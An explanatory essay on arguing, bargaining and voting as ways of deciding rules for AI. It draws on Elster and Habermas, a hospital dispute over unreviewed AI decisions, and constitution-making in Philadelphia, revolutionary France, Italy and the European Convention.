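# Bargaining and Deliberative Argument as Ways of Deciding Rules for AI

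## Three ways to settle a dispute over AI rules

People who disagree about what an artificial intelligence (AI) system may do have three basic ways of arriving at a rule. They can vote, bargain, or try to persuade one another. Political theorists have long disputed what separates these methods and when each deserves trust. Much of their vocabulary comes from Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, and Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026), a German philosopher. Both thought that argument can do things for a group that adding up its members' existing wishes cannot. Neither had AI in mind, and rules for AI add a complication because some of them must become conditions precise enough for a computer to check.

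Suppose a hospital installs an AI system that orders tests, adjusts drug doses and discharges patients from observation. The people involved cannot agree on how many of its decisions may take effect without a clinician's review. Managers want 60%, because reviews cost money and lengthen queues. Doctors and nurses want 20%, and a patients' group wants 10%.

The hospital could ask each group for its number and take the average, which comes to 30. This is aggregation, in which a fixed rule combines people's stated preferences into one decision without any attempt to change them. Majority voting is a familiar example. No group has to explain its number or listen to the others.

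The groups could also negotiate. The staff might say they will refuse overtime unless the figure falls to 20, and the managers might offer two more nurses on each shift if the staff accept 40. This is bargaining, which means reaching agreement by exchanging threats and promises. These work only if the other side believes them.

Or they could argue. A doctor shows that the system often misses sepsis in elderly patients. A manager replies that patients also die waiting for a review. Someone from the patients' group says that anyone who comes to harm should be able to ask a person why. Arguing, or deliberation, means seeking agreement by offering reasons meant to be valid for everyone concerned, including people who gain nothing by accepting them.

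Averaging, bargaining and argument could all lead to 30. With averaging, 30 would be a number that no group had asked for or defended. With bargaining, it would reflect the power each side had over the other. Argument, if it worked, would convince people that 30 is right.

### Elster's two contrasts

Elster's terms come from two essays on different subjects, which readers often conflate. *The Market and the Forum* (1986) contrasts two views of democratic politics. In the market view, people start with fixed wants and register them privately, much as shoppers do. The decisive act is the secret ballot, and the goal is the best compromise between irreconcilable interests. In the forum view, public discussion changes what people want. Elster was criticizing social choice theory, the study of rules that turn individual rankings of options into one collective ranking.

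Nine years later he drew a different distinction, between arguing and bargaining. "Strategic Uses of Argument" (1995), republished in French as *L'usage stratégique de l'argumentation* (2005), considers people who are trying to reach an agreement with one another, which leaves out the solitary voter. Such people either argue, making statements they claim are valid, or bargain, making threats and promises they claim are credible. He took his account of arguing from Habermas and his account of bargaining from Thomas Schelling, the American economist who studied strategy in conflicts.

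Making a threat credible is harder than it looks. If someone has to carry out a threat, it has already failed to prevent the event it was aimed at. Carrying it out usually hurts the person who made it and doesn't undo the event. Hospital managers who reason this way may conclude that staff would never give up their overtime pay over a lost argument about review, and so ignore the threat. Unions build strike funds partly to counter this reasoning.

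The market in Elster's 1986 essay differs from the bargaining in his 1995 essay. People casting secret ballots don't threaten each other, as a union and an employer can when they bargain. Yet Schwarzmantel, for example, credits Elster with a distinction between market and forum, then explains it as one between politics as bargaining and dialogue between equals. The two are easy to confuse because the 1986 essay itself mentions "arguing rather than bargaining" in passing and treats compromise as the goal of the market model. But merging them turns the objection that voting takes preferences as given into an objection to negotiation, and wrongly suggests that anything people do in public must be argument. In the 1995 essay, Elster treated publicity as a separate variable, so people can argue behind closed doors and bargain in the open.

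Elster later described the methods more plainly. In *Explicating Social Action*, a critical reading of Elster, the Oslo political scientist Eriksen (2009) writes that Elster's mature work treats arguing, bargaining and voting as steps in one idealised sequence of decision making. Eriksen asks whether bargaining and voting might instead both presuppose arguing.

Real negotiations mix the methods. Ulbert, Risse and Mueller (2004) place pure arguing and pure bargaining at opposite ends of a continuum and most actual talk in between, because people who bargain keep justifying their demands by norms and knowledge that others accept. Elster gives the example of pay talks. Workers who cannot legally strike still take part in them, and even where strikes are possible, the parties spend much of their time on facts such as the firm's finances or expected inflation. He remarks that nobody can bargain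 over such facts, any more than over tomorrow's weather. Similarly, the hospital's staff and managers can exchange concessions on nurses and reviews, but not on how often the system misses sepsis.

### The trouble with counting preferences as they stand

The best-known results in social choice theory are impossibility theorems, which prove that no voting rule can satisfy certain short lists of reasonable conditions all at once. Elster did not base his objections on them, because he thought they arise largely from how little information the theory uses. It records the order in which people rank options but not how strongly they feel. Better information might remove the impossibility, but his objections would remain.

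One problem is that sensible people misreport what they want when doing so gets them a better result. Under the hospital's averaging rule, the staff want 20 and expect 30, so they do better by writing down 0, which lowers the average to about 23. The managers can respond by writing 100, which raises it to about 37. Two of the three figures in the average then no longer reflect what the groups want. Elster pointed to work showing that honesty is always the best strategy under only two kinds of rule: dictatorship and a kind of lottery in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of first-choice votes. If people vote dishonestly, they may all prefer some other option to the one that looks best by their votes.

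That result applies to disputes in which people may rank the options in any order. The hospital's dispute is simpler when put as a single number. If each group likes a figure less the further it is from its favourite, the hospital can take the middle figure instead of the average. The middle figure is 20, and the managers cannot change it by writing 100 instead of 60. But a dispute over review would rarely be about a single number, since people also disagree about which decisions need review and who counts as a reviewer.

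Even honest preferences may be a poor basis for rules, because they can adapt to what seems possible, as in the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster objected to measuring welfare by people's own rankings. On that measure, the fox loses nothing when someone keeps him from the grapes, yet he thinks them sour only because he cannot have them. Patients at a hospital that has always been short of doctors may likewise say that they do not mind a machine deciding alone, but counting this as consent would mean using an effect of the shortage to justify it. Other people want a thing because it is out of reach, and would lose interest if they got it.

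Elster grouped these cases with conformity, the craving for novelty and the equally unreasonable resistance to it. In all of them, something other than the person's own judgement has shaped the want, so it is not autonomous. He admitted that he could not say positively what an autonomous preference is, and called his own attempt "singularly unhelpful". This matters in practice because somebody would have to decide which patients had merely adapted, and a manager would be an awkward choice.

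His remaining objection concerns the effects of preferences on other people. Society can defer to shoppers to the extent that their choices affect only themselves. Citizens' preferences are about situations that others have to live in, and those people may reasonably object to being ruled by someone's spite or carelessness. The managers' 60 is a preference about risks that patients run. Elster allowed that a voting rule might work if people affected one another only by dumping garbage in each other's backyards. But he thought it hopeless as a way of distributing welfare justly, and he noted that a vote among the living does nothing to stop them from dumping the garbage on future generations. The objection applies to AI with little change, because the people who set a system's rules are often not the people it makes decisions about.

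Defenders of aggregation have a reply, which Elster himself set out. If officials may discard preferences that they consider spiteful or adapted, they will use that power for their own ends, and this will do more harm than counting those preferences. The reply assumes that censorship is the only alternative to counting preferences as they are, and that censorship is always objectionable. Robert Goodin disputed the second assumption in "Laundering Preferences". As Elster reports the paper, Goodin held that people can acceptably censor themselves by filtering their own preferences before these count towards a decision. Habermas's answer to the first assumption is that public discussion might change the preferences so that nobody needs to censor them.

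### The case for discussion

Elster argued that people's hope in discussion rests on two premises. One is that some arguments cannot be made in public. If a manager tells a public meeting that the hospital should skip reviews because her bonus depends on it, she has not given the meeting a reason, because by joining the debate she agreed to talk about what is good for the hospital and its patients. Elster regarded this as a point about what public debate is, so no survey of meetings could refute it.

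The ban on openly selfish arguments secures, by itself, only lip service to the common good. The case for discussion also needs a psychological premise, that people who keep professing concern for the common good end up having it. Elster traced this idea to the French philosopher Blaise Pascal, who held that a person who goes through the motions of faith will come to believe. One possible explanation is that people dislike a gap between their words and their beliefs and close it by changing their beliefs. But a preference formed this way is no more autonomous than that of the fox in the fable, who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Elster thought that defenders of discussion have to make a stronger claim, that people who speak in the voice of reason expose themselves to reasons.

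He sympathised with this view but listed seven objections to show where it needed strengthening. One is that demanding discussions attract people with time, confidence and sometimes a taste for power, who tend to be privileged. Another is that people may hold ultimate values that no amount of talk will reconcile. A third is that time for discussion always runs out, often sooner when the matter is important, and then someone has to count votes. Discussion can therefore supplement aggregation but never replace it.

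Other problems come from how discussion affects the participants. Groups can reinforce their members' errors, turning private mistakes that would partly cancel out in a ballot into one large shared mistake. Members may also drift towards the majority because it is the majority. For that reason Elster said he would trust a decision more if some people had voted against it. He added that a little discussion can be worse than none when it leads only some participants to seek the common good. For example, if hospital staff honestly revised their figure after studying the evidence while managers only pretended to reconsider theirs, the outcome would shift in the managers' favour.

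The most damaging objection, judging by how much of the theory it affects, is that people can sincerely reach selfish conclusions. Usually many arrangements would leave everyone better off than no arrangement, and each gives an extra benefit to a particular group. That group grows fond of the arrangement that favors it and finds a theory of how the world works on which only that arrangement serves the common good. Elster's example was the economic theory behind the early Reagan administration, whose supporters he suspected of wishful thinking, not lying. Such people pass the test of public argument without giving anything up, and years of professing the common good will not change them, because they already believe they serve it. This kind of belief survives most easily where experts disagree about causes and effects, as they often do about AI. Managers who sincerely believe that unreviewed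 decisions save lives by shortening queues could defend that view at any public meeting until someone measured the queues.

### Habermas on understanding and on fair bargains

The theory behind these premises starts by distinguishing two ways people coordinate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* defines strategic action, in his sense, as trying to get the result one wants by influencing others, often through language. Communicative action is coordinating with others by reaching a shared understanding.

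Understanding depends on what Habermas called validity claims. He held that every serious statement makes three of them at once: that what the speaker says is true, that it is right by the norms that apply, and that the speaker means it. For example, a nurse might tell the managers that they must not let the system discharge patients on its own. A manager may answer that the system doesn't do this, which disputes the truth of what she assumes. He may say that the decision is the managers' to make, which disputes its rightness, or that she only wants to protect her job, which disputes her sincerity. By speaking, the nurse has implicitly guaranteed that she can give good reasons if challenged. Someone who makes a threat gives no such guarantee and only has to make the threat believable.

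Philosophers have disputed most of Habermas's account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the complaint that he assumed, without showing, that there are exactly three validity claims, since a listener can also reject a remark for its volume or style. Most commentators also think his arguments fail to establish one of his boldest theses, that strategic action depends on communicative action and never the reverse. Several critics have objected that he tended to equate strategic action with selfishness. This matters in practice, since a patients' group that threatens to go to the newspapers is acting strategically on behalf of people other than its own members. The distinction between strategic and communicative action is still usable, as some of the critics agree, because it concerns how people deal with each other rather than their motives.

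Habermas considered bargaining legitimate under certain conditions. In *Legitimation Crisis* (1973), he treated compromise as the option left when people can find no norm that expresses an interest they all share. In *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), his main work on law and democracy, he held that a law is legitimate only if all citizens could assent to it in a properly constituted process of public discussion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that process may include fair compromises alongside moral, ethical and practical reasons.

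Goodnight explains this more fully in *Predicaments of Communication, Argument, and Power* (2003). In discussion, people try to convince one another, and they succeed when everyone accepts the conclusion for the same reasons. In bargaining, they look for a balance between different interests, and each party may accept the result for its own reasons. Goodnight gives the example of feminists and religious fundamentalists who campaign together against pornography but agree on almost nothing else. In the hospital, managers might accept 30 because it saves money, while the patients accept it because the hospital has promised an independent complaints officer.

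On this account, such a bargain is legitimate only if the parties find it fair, and they can settle whether it is fair only by arguing. Goodnight treats the norms of bargaining as special cases of the norms of argument. In Habermas's list, those norms require that nobody with something relevant to contribute is excluded, that everyone has an equal opportunity to contribute, that people mean what they say, and that nobody is coerced. Bargaining cannot fully satisfy the rule against coercion, since threats are among its tools. The requirements of inclusion and equal opportunity carry over more easily. By that standard, a deal on review that the managers and doctors made without the patients would be defective, even if both signatories were content with it.

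Goodnight also separates bargaining from strategic action, because strategic action typically works by deception whereas bargainers form an informed estimate of one another's strength. This is narrower than the usual definition. Under the encyclopedia's definition, an open and honest threat is also strategic action, because the person making it is trying to influence others for the sake of a result. Habermas is probably better read as accepting some strategic action, provided that people defend the procedure around it with reasons. Even a fair procedure does not change how strong the parties are. Eriksen stresses that what people can do outside a negotiation decides what they get from it, and a patients' group cannot refuse overtime as workers can.

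### What argument is supposed to add

Three benefits stand out from this literature as things that argument can offer and a count of fixed preferences cannot.

Argument may change people's derived preferences, for things they want because of their expected effects, or their fundamental preferences, for things they want in themselves. The managers want 60 unreviewed decisions because they expect shorter queues. If a trial shows that the queues stay the same, they may lower their demand to 30 without changing their values. The patient who wants a human being to be answerable for every discharge may want this whatever the error rates turn out to be. Evidence changes derived preferences fairly easily. Elster and Habermas discuss the further hope that argument will change people's concern for others. If people propose different numbers after a discussion, the new numbers alone do not show which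 kind of preference changed.

Argument also makes people give reasons, which can be useful even if nobody changes sides. A speaker who claims that something is right is expected to defend it, and others can then hold the speaker to that defence. If the hospital records that it allowed 30 because a trial had found no additional harm at that level, the staff know what evidence would reopen the question, which they could not learn from an average.

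The last benefit is the laundering of self-interest, a term with two nearly opposite senses. Goodin uses it to mean that people who have to defend a demand in terms of the common good drop the parts they cannot defend. It can also mean disguise, as in money laundering, when the selfish demand survives but is made to look respectable. Elster called this disguise an impartial equivalent, a general principle that a self-interested speaker substitutes for an open demand, and he drew many examples from constitution-making. Both kinds of laundering can occur in the same speech.

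Bargaining and arguing are hard to tell apart. Elster's 1995 essay assumes that all speakers are rational and self-interested, an assumption he called unrealistic but adopted to see how much it could explain. Eriksen replies that observers cannot be sure of anyone's real motives and that bargaining is as hard to identify as arguing, so theorists should use evidence to decide which is happening in a given case. For evidence, observers can look at whether positions changed, whether anyone gave reasons that others could test, and whether a party got less than it first demanded.

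Advocates of public participation often claim that it also educates those who take part. Elster thought this benefit was real but could not justify participation. Citizens gain self-respect from a campaign because they believe it might succeed, just as chess players enjoy the game because they are trying to win. A forum on hospital AI that existed mainly to improve its participants, and had no chance of affecting the rule, would probably fail to improve them.

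However people agree on a rule for an AI system, a machine must then be able to check it. Researchers who want mathematical guarantees about AI behaviour work with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings; for the hospital, it would give the chance that a wrong discharge leads to a death. A safety specification states precisely which outcomes the system must avoid or keep below a set probability, such as one serious injury in 10,000 unreviewed decisions. A verifier is a procedure that proves, relative to the world model, that the system meets the specification. The number 30 fits easily into this scheme, but the demand that a patient should be able to ask someone why must first be translated into an outcome with a probability attached.

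## Constitution-makers who argued and bargained

Elster applied his distinction between arguing and bargaining to two assemblies that wrote constitutions. The Federal Convention, which drafted the United States Constitution in Philadelphia in 1787, debated in secret. The French Constituent Assembly sat from 1789 to 1791 in front of spectators who constantly interrupted it.

Constitution-makers are under pressure both to argue and to bargain. They write rules for future generations who have no representatives among them, so others expect them to give impartial reasons. But countries usually write constitutions in a crisis, when some delegates can make powerful threats involving soldiers, crowds or secession.

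Elster attributed the differences between the two assemblies to their procedures, chiefly secrecy in Philadelphia and publicity in France. He did so as a working strategy and did not claim that procedure explained everything. The French assembly sat in the middle of a revolution, so the comparison can suggest the effects of publicity but cannot separate them from those of the revolution. Scholars also disagree about what motivated the delegates. Few still accept Charles Beard's thesis that the men in Philadelphia mainly pursued their own economic interests. Robert McGuire analyzed their votes statistically and found that those interests had some influence, though less than the economic interests of the people they represented.

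### Threats and warnings

In Philadelphia, states threatened to leave the Union unless they got their way on particular clauses. As Elster tells it, the threat over slavery succeeded and the threat over proportional representation in the Senate failed. Southern delegates barely tried to defend slavery as moral, though Charles Pinckney said the example of the whole world justified it, an argument Elster thought feeble. Mostly they threatened to leave and warned that their states might refuse to ratify a constitution that harmed slaveholders. The result was a compromise between the slave states and the trading states.

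The quarrel over the Senate involved more principle. Large states wanted representation in proportion to population because it treated individuals alike, while small states wanted equal votes because that treated states alike. Both principles were impartial, but each suited the states that invoked it. On June 30 Gunning Bedford of Delaware said that if the large states dissolved the confederation, the small ones would find "some foreign ally of more honor and good faith". Gouverneur Morris answered on July 5 that the country must unite, and that if persuasion does not unite it, "the sword will".

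Both sides then backed away. A colleague explained that Morris had only described the likely consequences of anarchy. Bedford said he had meant that foreign powers might see an advantage in taking up the small states' cause. The small states eventually got their equal votes, but the outcome does not show whether fairness or fear of a break-up persuaded the other delegates.

In France, the main threats came from outside the hall. In early July 1789 the King reinforced his troops near Versailles, where the Assembly was sitting. The deputy Mirabeau warned him that soldiers might forget their contract and remember that they were men. When the Assembly asked the King to withdraw the troops, he offered to move the Assembly to a town further from Paris. The deputies refused. In Elster's reading, they did not want to lose the Paris crowds, their own means of pressure on the King. They asked again,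 and after the Bastille fell the next day, the King gave way.

Bedford, Morris and Mirabeau all used the difference between a threat and a warning. In Elster's terms, a threat is about what the speaker will do, and a warning is about what will happen whatever the speaker does. A union leader who says "we will strike" has to make the threat believable. If the leader instead says "I won't be able to stop my members from striking", that is a factual claim. The employer may suspect that the leader could stop them, but cannot be sure, since the leader knows the members better. The warning also lets the leader avoid looking like a bully.

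Elster did not think that replacing threats with warnings makes agreements fairer. Not everyone can do it. A union can warn of its members' anger, but an employer cannot describe a lockout as beyond its control. People may also create the danger they warn about. Elster suspected, though historians disagree, that radical deputies used their contacts in the Paris press to stir up the crowds so that they could truthfully warn moderate deputies that their lives were at risk. Such a plan requires more precise control over a crowd than anyone has.

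### Secrecy in Philadelphia

James Madison, a leading delegate to the Federal Convention, later defended its secrecy. If members had committed themselves in public at the start, he said, they would have felt bound to keep their positions for the sake of consistency. In secret, a man kept an opinion only as long as he believed it and stayed "open to the force of argument". To make it easier to change their minds, the delegates also sometimes met as a "Committee of the Whole", in which they could take preliminary votes without binding themselves.

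One debate supports Madison's account. Elbridge Gerry wanted to limit the number of new western states so that they could never outnumber the Atlantic states. Roger Sherman replied that the delegates' own grandchildren might live in the west, which was still an appeal to interest. George Mason argued that new states should have equal status because this was right in itself, even if it later proved inconvenient. Elster points out in *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process* that Mason's argument rests on fairness, not on the long-term interests of anyone's family. The new states got equal standing, although they had no delegates to bargain for it.

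Enslaved people had no delegates either, and no such argument succeeded on their behalf. One possible explanation, suggested by the political scientist Calvin Jillson, is that ideas decided the choice between institutions in Philadelphia only where interests were not at stake. Western states were a distant prospect in 1787, whereas slavery was already a source of wealth. If Jillson was right, secrecy helped delegates change their minds mainly on matters where they had little to lose.

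Secrecy also made hard bargaining easier, an effect Madison did not mention. People who negotiate in private have less need to present their demands as good for everyone. Elster thought southern delegates might have had to be more careful about slavery if the public had been listening. The records of the Federal Convention contain both very good arguments and very hard bargains, and Elster found neither in the records of the French debates.

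### Instructions and roll calls in France

Many French deputies arrived with instructions from their constituents. Some had been told to support an absolute royal veto, which would let the King block laws permanently, and some to insist that the clergy, the nobility and the commoners vote as separate blocks. The Assembly set such instructions aside. Emmanuel-Joseph Sieyès, one of its main theorists, defended this by arguing that nobody could discover the will of the nation by adding up the deputies' lists of complaints. If people formed their opinions at home, voted, and went home when there was no majority, they would never hear one another. He said representatives had to be able to listen and change their minds in order to form a common will.

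Sieyès made the case against aggregation almost two centuries before Elster's 1986 essay. His point also shows that instructions work differently in bargaining and in argument. Delaware's delegates went to Philadelphia with orders, which they had asked for, to insist on equal votes for the states. Such orders help a bargainer, who can truthfully say he has no authority to give way, but they hinder someone who is supposed to be open to persuasion.

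The deputies had freed themselves from their constituents, but they then came under pressure from the public. They had planned to meet in full session only two days a week and otherwise work in committees. Jean-Joseph Mounier, the leader of the moderates, favoured committees because they encouraged "cool reason" and protected members from vanity and the fear of disapproval. The radical deputy Bouche wanted large meetings because they kept up revolutionary fervour. Bouche won, and full sessions soon replaced committee work. The radicals also insisted on voting by roll call, which let members and spectators identify anyone who opposed radical measures, and lists of names circulated in Paris.

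The Assembly rejected a second chamber on September 10, 1789, and the next day it gave the King only a suspensive veto, which could delay laws but not stop them. Elster attributes both results largely to deputies who feared for their lives, many of whom spoke and voted against their convictions. Like every other speaker in the Assembly, they gave public-spirited reasons, so someone who read only the speeches could mistake intimidation for persuasion.

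Mounier could probably have done better by bargaining. In late August, three radical leaders, Barnave, Duport and Alexandre Lameth, had met him privately and offered a trade. He would get his two chambers and an absolute veto for the King. In return, the King would lose the right to dissolve the Assembly, the upper chamber would have only a suspensive veto, and periodic conventions would revise the constitution. Mounier refused, and wrote afterwards that it was wrong to make concessions on matters of principle. He may also have doubted that the three men could deliver the votes, and later historians thought he was confident of winning.

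Parties to such trades often doubt that the other side will deliver, because the votes take place at different times and whoever gets what they want first can then break the bargain. Elster (2015) noted that vote trading is easier to sustain when members of a constituent assembly expect to go on working together as legislators, since those who cheat can expect others to retaliate. Mounier lost on both points that the radicals had been prepared to concede.

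### Why selfish speakers argue

In his essay on the strategic uses of argument, Elster asked why people who care only about their own interests would give impartial reasons when they could make threats or call for an immediate vote. He found five explanations and thought there were probably more.

People may give way to someone who appears to be acting on principle if they believe she would rather lose than compromise. Elster thought this tactic appeals mainly to people with little bargaining power, who can't threaten much else. The patients' group in the hospital dispute can't threaten to refuse overtime, but it can claim that patients have a right to a human answer to every complaint and decline to trade it away.

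Impartial language can also hide a deal. Jonathan Macey, a legal scholar, argued that legislators describe laws made for special interests as laws for the public good because this makes it harder for the losers to find out what happened, so the legislators lose less support.

If some members of an assembly gain from a proposal, others lose and the rest are indifferent, both sides have a reason to argue in impartial terms, because such arguments can win over the indifferent members. These members may be persuaded even if they know that the speakers are selfish and notice a speaker using opposite principles on different days. Elster says that speakers must be consistent to deceive people but not to persuade them.

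Speakers may also be obeying a social norm. The sociologist James Coleman observed that members of an assembly disapprove of proposals that nobody can justify by their benefits to the group. Coleman thought self-interest could explain where this norm came from. Elster rejected that explanation but agreed that a selfish person may follow the norm to avoid punishment.

The last explanation, which Elster credited to Stephen Bundy, is that a fair-sounding reason lets the minority give in without humiliation. A majority that simply imposes its will may provoke the minority into doing serious damage. Elster thought that experiments with the ultimatum game gave this some support. In the game, one person proposes how to divide a sum of money and another accepts or rejects the division. People often reject small offers, even though both players then get nothing.

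All these explanations require some people to be sincere, or at least to be believed sincere. Pretending to be committed to principle would impress nobody if everyone knew that all such commitments were false. Elster suggested that a few impartial people could therefore cause many selfish ones to imitate them. He borrowed the idea from work by David Kreps and others on how a few cooperative people can induce others to cooperate, and he admitted that he did not know whether their proof would apply to his case.

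Some constitution-makers have been sincere. After the fall of communism in Czechoslovakia, Václav Havel and his advisers wrote the rules for electing the assembly that would draft a new constitution. Havel preferred a majority system, under which their movement could have swept the election, but they chose proportional representation so that all political tendencies, including the Communists, would have seats.

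### Arguments that fit too well

A selfish speaker who makes an impartial argument should choose one that gives up enough of their interest to be believed but still leaves them something to gain. An argument that matches their interest perfectly makes listeners suspicious. If rich people propose a tax cut for all the rich and nobody else, and say that everyone will eventually benefit, others will notice that the rich benefit first. The rich would probably do better to support a cut for some of the rich and some poorer people. A cut for the poor alone would be easier still to defend, but the rich would get nothing from it.

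Yale University found such an argument in the 1920s. Its administrators wanted to admit fewer Jewish students, but a scandal at Harvard had just shown the risk of open quotas, so they adopted a policy of geographic diversity instead. Many Jewish applicants came from New York, so preferring applicants from other places reduced how many were admitted. The policy never mentioned religion, and it could help a Jewish applicant from Milwaukee or hurt a Protestant from Hoboken. This imperfect fit was useful because critics could not easily accuse Yale of religious discrimination.

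Literacy tests for voters worked in a similar way. Madison defended a property requirement for senators by arguing that it would protect the people against themselves, but a rule that the wealthy propose in favor of the wealthy invites suspicion. Literacy was correlated with property closely enough to serve as a substitute, but not so closely that the self-interest was obvious. At various times in American history, people also used literacy as a pretext for keeping Black people or Catholics out of politics. An AI company that asks governments to require safety measures it already takes will face suspicion because the rule fits its own interests so closely.

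### Whether hypocrisy civilizes

Elster concluded that powerful people who must find an impartial argument cannot use their full bargaining power, because any argument that others will accept has to give something to the weak. He thought the results were fairer on average than those of open bargaining, even if every speaker is a hypocrite. He called this "the civilizing force of hypocrisy".

Elster did not claim that argument is more efficient than bargaining. Bargainers may misrepresent what they want and end up with a deal worse for everyone than the one they could have reached honestly. They may also fail to agree because they do not believe each other's promises or have committed themselves to incompatible positions. People who argue from principle can get stuck too, since principles are hard to abandon. In public, they may exaggerate their differences or compete to sound more radical.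 A more equal result is also not always fairer. If the stronger party deserves its advantage, an impartial argument may leave it with less than its due. Elster thought luck and exploitation explain most advantages better than hard work does, but he did not think he could prove this.

He then ranked four ways of reaching a decision, judging them on efficiency and fairness together. He asked readers not to inquire how the two combine, and conceded that some might find all of it too speculative.

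| Setting | Arguing | Bargaining |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | Best | Second or third |
| Public | Second or third | Worst |

In this ranking, argument is better than bargaining in the same setting, and either is better in private than in public. But people cannot simply choose private argument, the best combination, because closed settings encourage bargaining and publicity encourages argument. The practical choice is usually between private bargaining and public argument, and Elster declined to say which is better in general.

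His own historical evidence only partly supports the optimistic conclusion. The southern delegates' bargain over slavery is a strong example of what can happen when people don't need to justify their demands, but it does not show that justification would have produced a better result. French deputies debated in public and in the language of universal rights, yet they found impartial reasons for excluding people. Opponents of citizenship for Jews said that Jews did not perform military service, and Sieyès defended denying women the vote by saying that they did not contribute to public life. At Yale, hypocrisy gave some Jewish applicants from outside the northeast a better chance than an open quota would have, but the policy still achieved what the administrators wanted.

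The roll calls in Paris are a different problem for Elster's mechanism, which requires the powerful to disguise their interests from an audience that cares about fairness. In September 1789 the moderates disguised their views, and their audience included people who might kill them. Their hypocrisy protected them but also strengthened the people they feared.

Elster's 1986 objection to public discussion, that people come to believe whichever theory of the common good benefits them, is also a problem for his 1995 argument, which deals with calculating hypocrites. He acknowledged that self-deception is common too, and quoted Alexis de Tocqueville, who had sat in the French assembly of 1848 and thought that politicians seldom act without conviction. Tocqueville wrote that they have a useful ability to form temporary convictions that match their current interests. Hypocrites weaken their demands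 because they know that a perfect fit between their arguments and their interests looks suspicious. Sincere believers have no such reason to hold back, since they see the fit as evidence that they are right. Sincere people could thus end up proposing less fair rules than hypocrites would. Listeners may still resist them, but they will have to refute the theory instead of exposing a motive.

Elster recommended that assemblies writing constitutions combine secret committees with public debates in the full assembly. He thought Philadelphia had too little publicity and France too much, and that Spain may have come close to the right balance in 1978. He also wanted assemblies to meet away from major cities and armed forces, and to work to a deadline so that nobody could win by delaying. He thought they should not also serve as ordinary legislatures, because legislators tend to write constitutions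 that give legislatures too much power.

Italy used the mixed arrangement in 1946–47, when a 75-member commission, divided into three subcommittees, drafted the constitution in private before the full assembly debated it in public. Damele's *Argumentative Hypocrisy and Constituent Debates* describes a dispute in the commission over a motion to limit the constitution to concrete rules and leave out general programmes. Amintore Fanfani, a Christian Democrat who had signed the motion, partly accepted the Communist leader's argument against it, and the commission approved a reworded version that both sides could interpret in their own way. Damele thinks Fanfani could hardly have shifted this way before the full assembly.

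It is hard to tell whether Fanfani was persuaded or was making a deal. Elster (2000), in a passage from *Arguing and Bargaining in Two Constituent Assemblies* that Damele quotes, gave two signs of a real change of mind. People may openly reject their earlier view and try to undo decisions based on it, or they may accept an argument that goes against their own interest. Neither sign is infallible. The Italian parties' dispute over marriage ended in something closer to a trade. Christian Democrats wanted the constitution to say that marriage was indissoluble, and the left did not. Their negotiators agreed to call the family a "natural society", a phrase with several possible meanings, and the Communist leader told his members how to vote so that the wording would pass.

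### The European Convention

A later assembly, the European Convention, gave researchers a better comparison because some of the questions it considered had already come up under different procedures. European Union (EU) governments traditionally revised the EU's treaties at intergovernmental conferences, where their representatives negotiated in private under binding instructions and every state had a veto. The conferences that produced the treaties of Amsterdam (1997) and Nice (2000) left several institutional questions unresolved. Governments then convened the Convention, which met from February 2002 to July 2003 to prepare the next conference.

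The Convention had 105 members, their alternates, a president and two vice-presidents. Most were members of national parliaments or of the European Parliament, and their institutions did not bind them. Its debates and documents were open to the public, although its steering group, the Praesidium, met in private. It worked by consensus, a term it deliberately never defined. Members first spent a long phase listening to one another, then met in eleven working groups, and only then negotiated over a text. They agreed on a single draft constitutional treaty that went well beyond the Treaty of Nice.

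Kleine and Risse (2005), in *Arguing and Persuasion in the European Convention*, designed a study to test whether argument explained this. They distinguished a consensus from a compromise by three signs: the result was surprising, it went beyond what the least willing party would have accepted at the start, and the participants gave the same reasons for it. An agreement counted as surprising if earlier conferences had discussed the question without settling it. It also had to survive the conference that followed. A change of government or a package deal would count as a rival explanation.

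Kleine and Risse's 2005 paper is a plan for comparing two disputes and contains no results. In the first, the Convention agreed to give the EU a single legal personality, making it one legal entity that could have a single constitutional treaty. Negotiators at Amsterdam and Nice had failed to agree on this. In the second, the Convention did not agree to introduce majority voting on foreign and security policy. Kleine and Risse planned to trace both disputes through speeches, position papers, press reports and interviews, and to compare them with the way the Praesidium handled institutional questions. They warned that so few cases could hardly yield general conclusions. They also picked the disputes by their outcomes, so the study is better suited to showing how persuasion might have worked than how often it works.

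Its main hypothesis bears on Elster's ranking. Elster expected a public audience to force people to sound impartial. Jeffrey Checkel, a scholar of international relations, replied that negotiators before an audience fall into ritual speeches, and that persuasion works better in private. Kleine and Risse thought that each could be right in different circumstances. They expected public argument to work when people are unsure what they want and need the audience's consent. Many Convention members were in this position, since some came from countries that had not yet joined the EU and few had fixed instructions. The members also enforced a norm like the one Coleman described. When Erwin Teufel, who represented the German states, demanded a list dividing powers between the EU and its members, others thought his reasons out of place because he had not connected them to a common good.

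Other researchers thought argument mattered less. Paul Magnette and Kalypso Nicolaïdis, whose work Kleine and Risse discuss, found deliberation mainly on questions of simplification, where preferences were weak and consequences hard to predict. On more important questions, members knew that governments would have the final say, and they returned to diplomatic bargaining. Kleine and Risse objected that this account risks circularity if scholars decide which issues were important only after seeing how people negotiated over them. Kleine (2005) attributed the agreement partly to leadership by the Praesidium, which she argued influenced both the negotiations and their result.

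Later events support the more sceptical view on voting power. Poland and Spain rejected the Convention's proposed "double majority" rule for votes among governments, which helped to wreck a summit in December 2003. Governments settled the question only in June 2004, after Spain had elected a new government and the Irish presidency had mediated. Whatever agreement its members had reached by argument, the Convention failed to persuade French and Dutch voters, who rejected the treaty in 2005.

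Five years after the original plan, *Deliberation in negotiations* (Risse and Kleine, 2010) still described the question of when arguments change negotiators' preferences as a research frontier.

### Lobbyists and governments in Brussels

In *Deliberation Behind Closed Doors* (2007), the Swedish political scientist Daniel Naurin tested the effect of publicity by comparing what business lobbyists wrote to officials in private with what they said in public. He did not find the civilizing effect that the theory predicts, because the lobbyists already appealed to the public interest in private. This makes sense if they were mainly trying to persuade the officials, since a Commission official is no more likely than a newspaper reader to be moved by a company's wish for higher profits.

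Naurin also studied the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate legislation. Much of its detailed work takes place in working groups of national officials. Naurin (2007), in *Safe Enough To Argue?*, surveyed representatives from every member state to find out how often these officials argue. A survey has an advantage over transcripts here, because friendly bargainers also give reasons. An official may explain a position to change other people's minds, or to help them find a deal that suits everybody. Naurin therefore asked officials why they gave reasons as well as whether they did, though people may describe their own motives generously.

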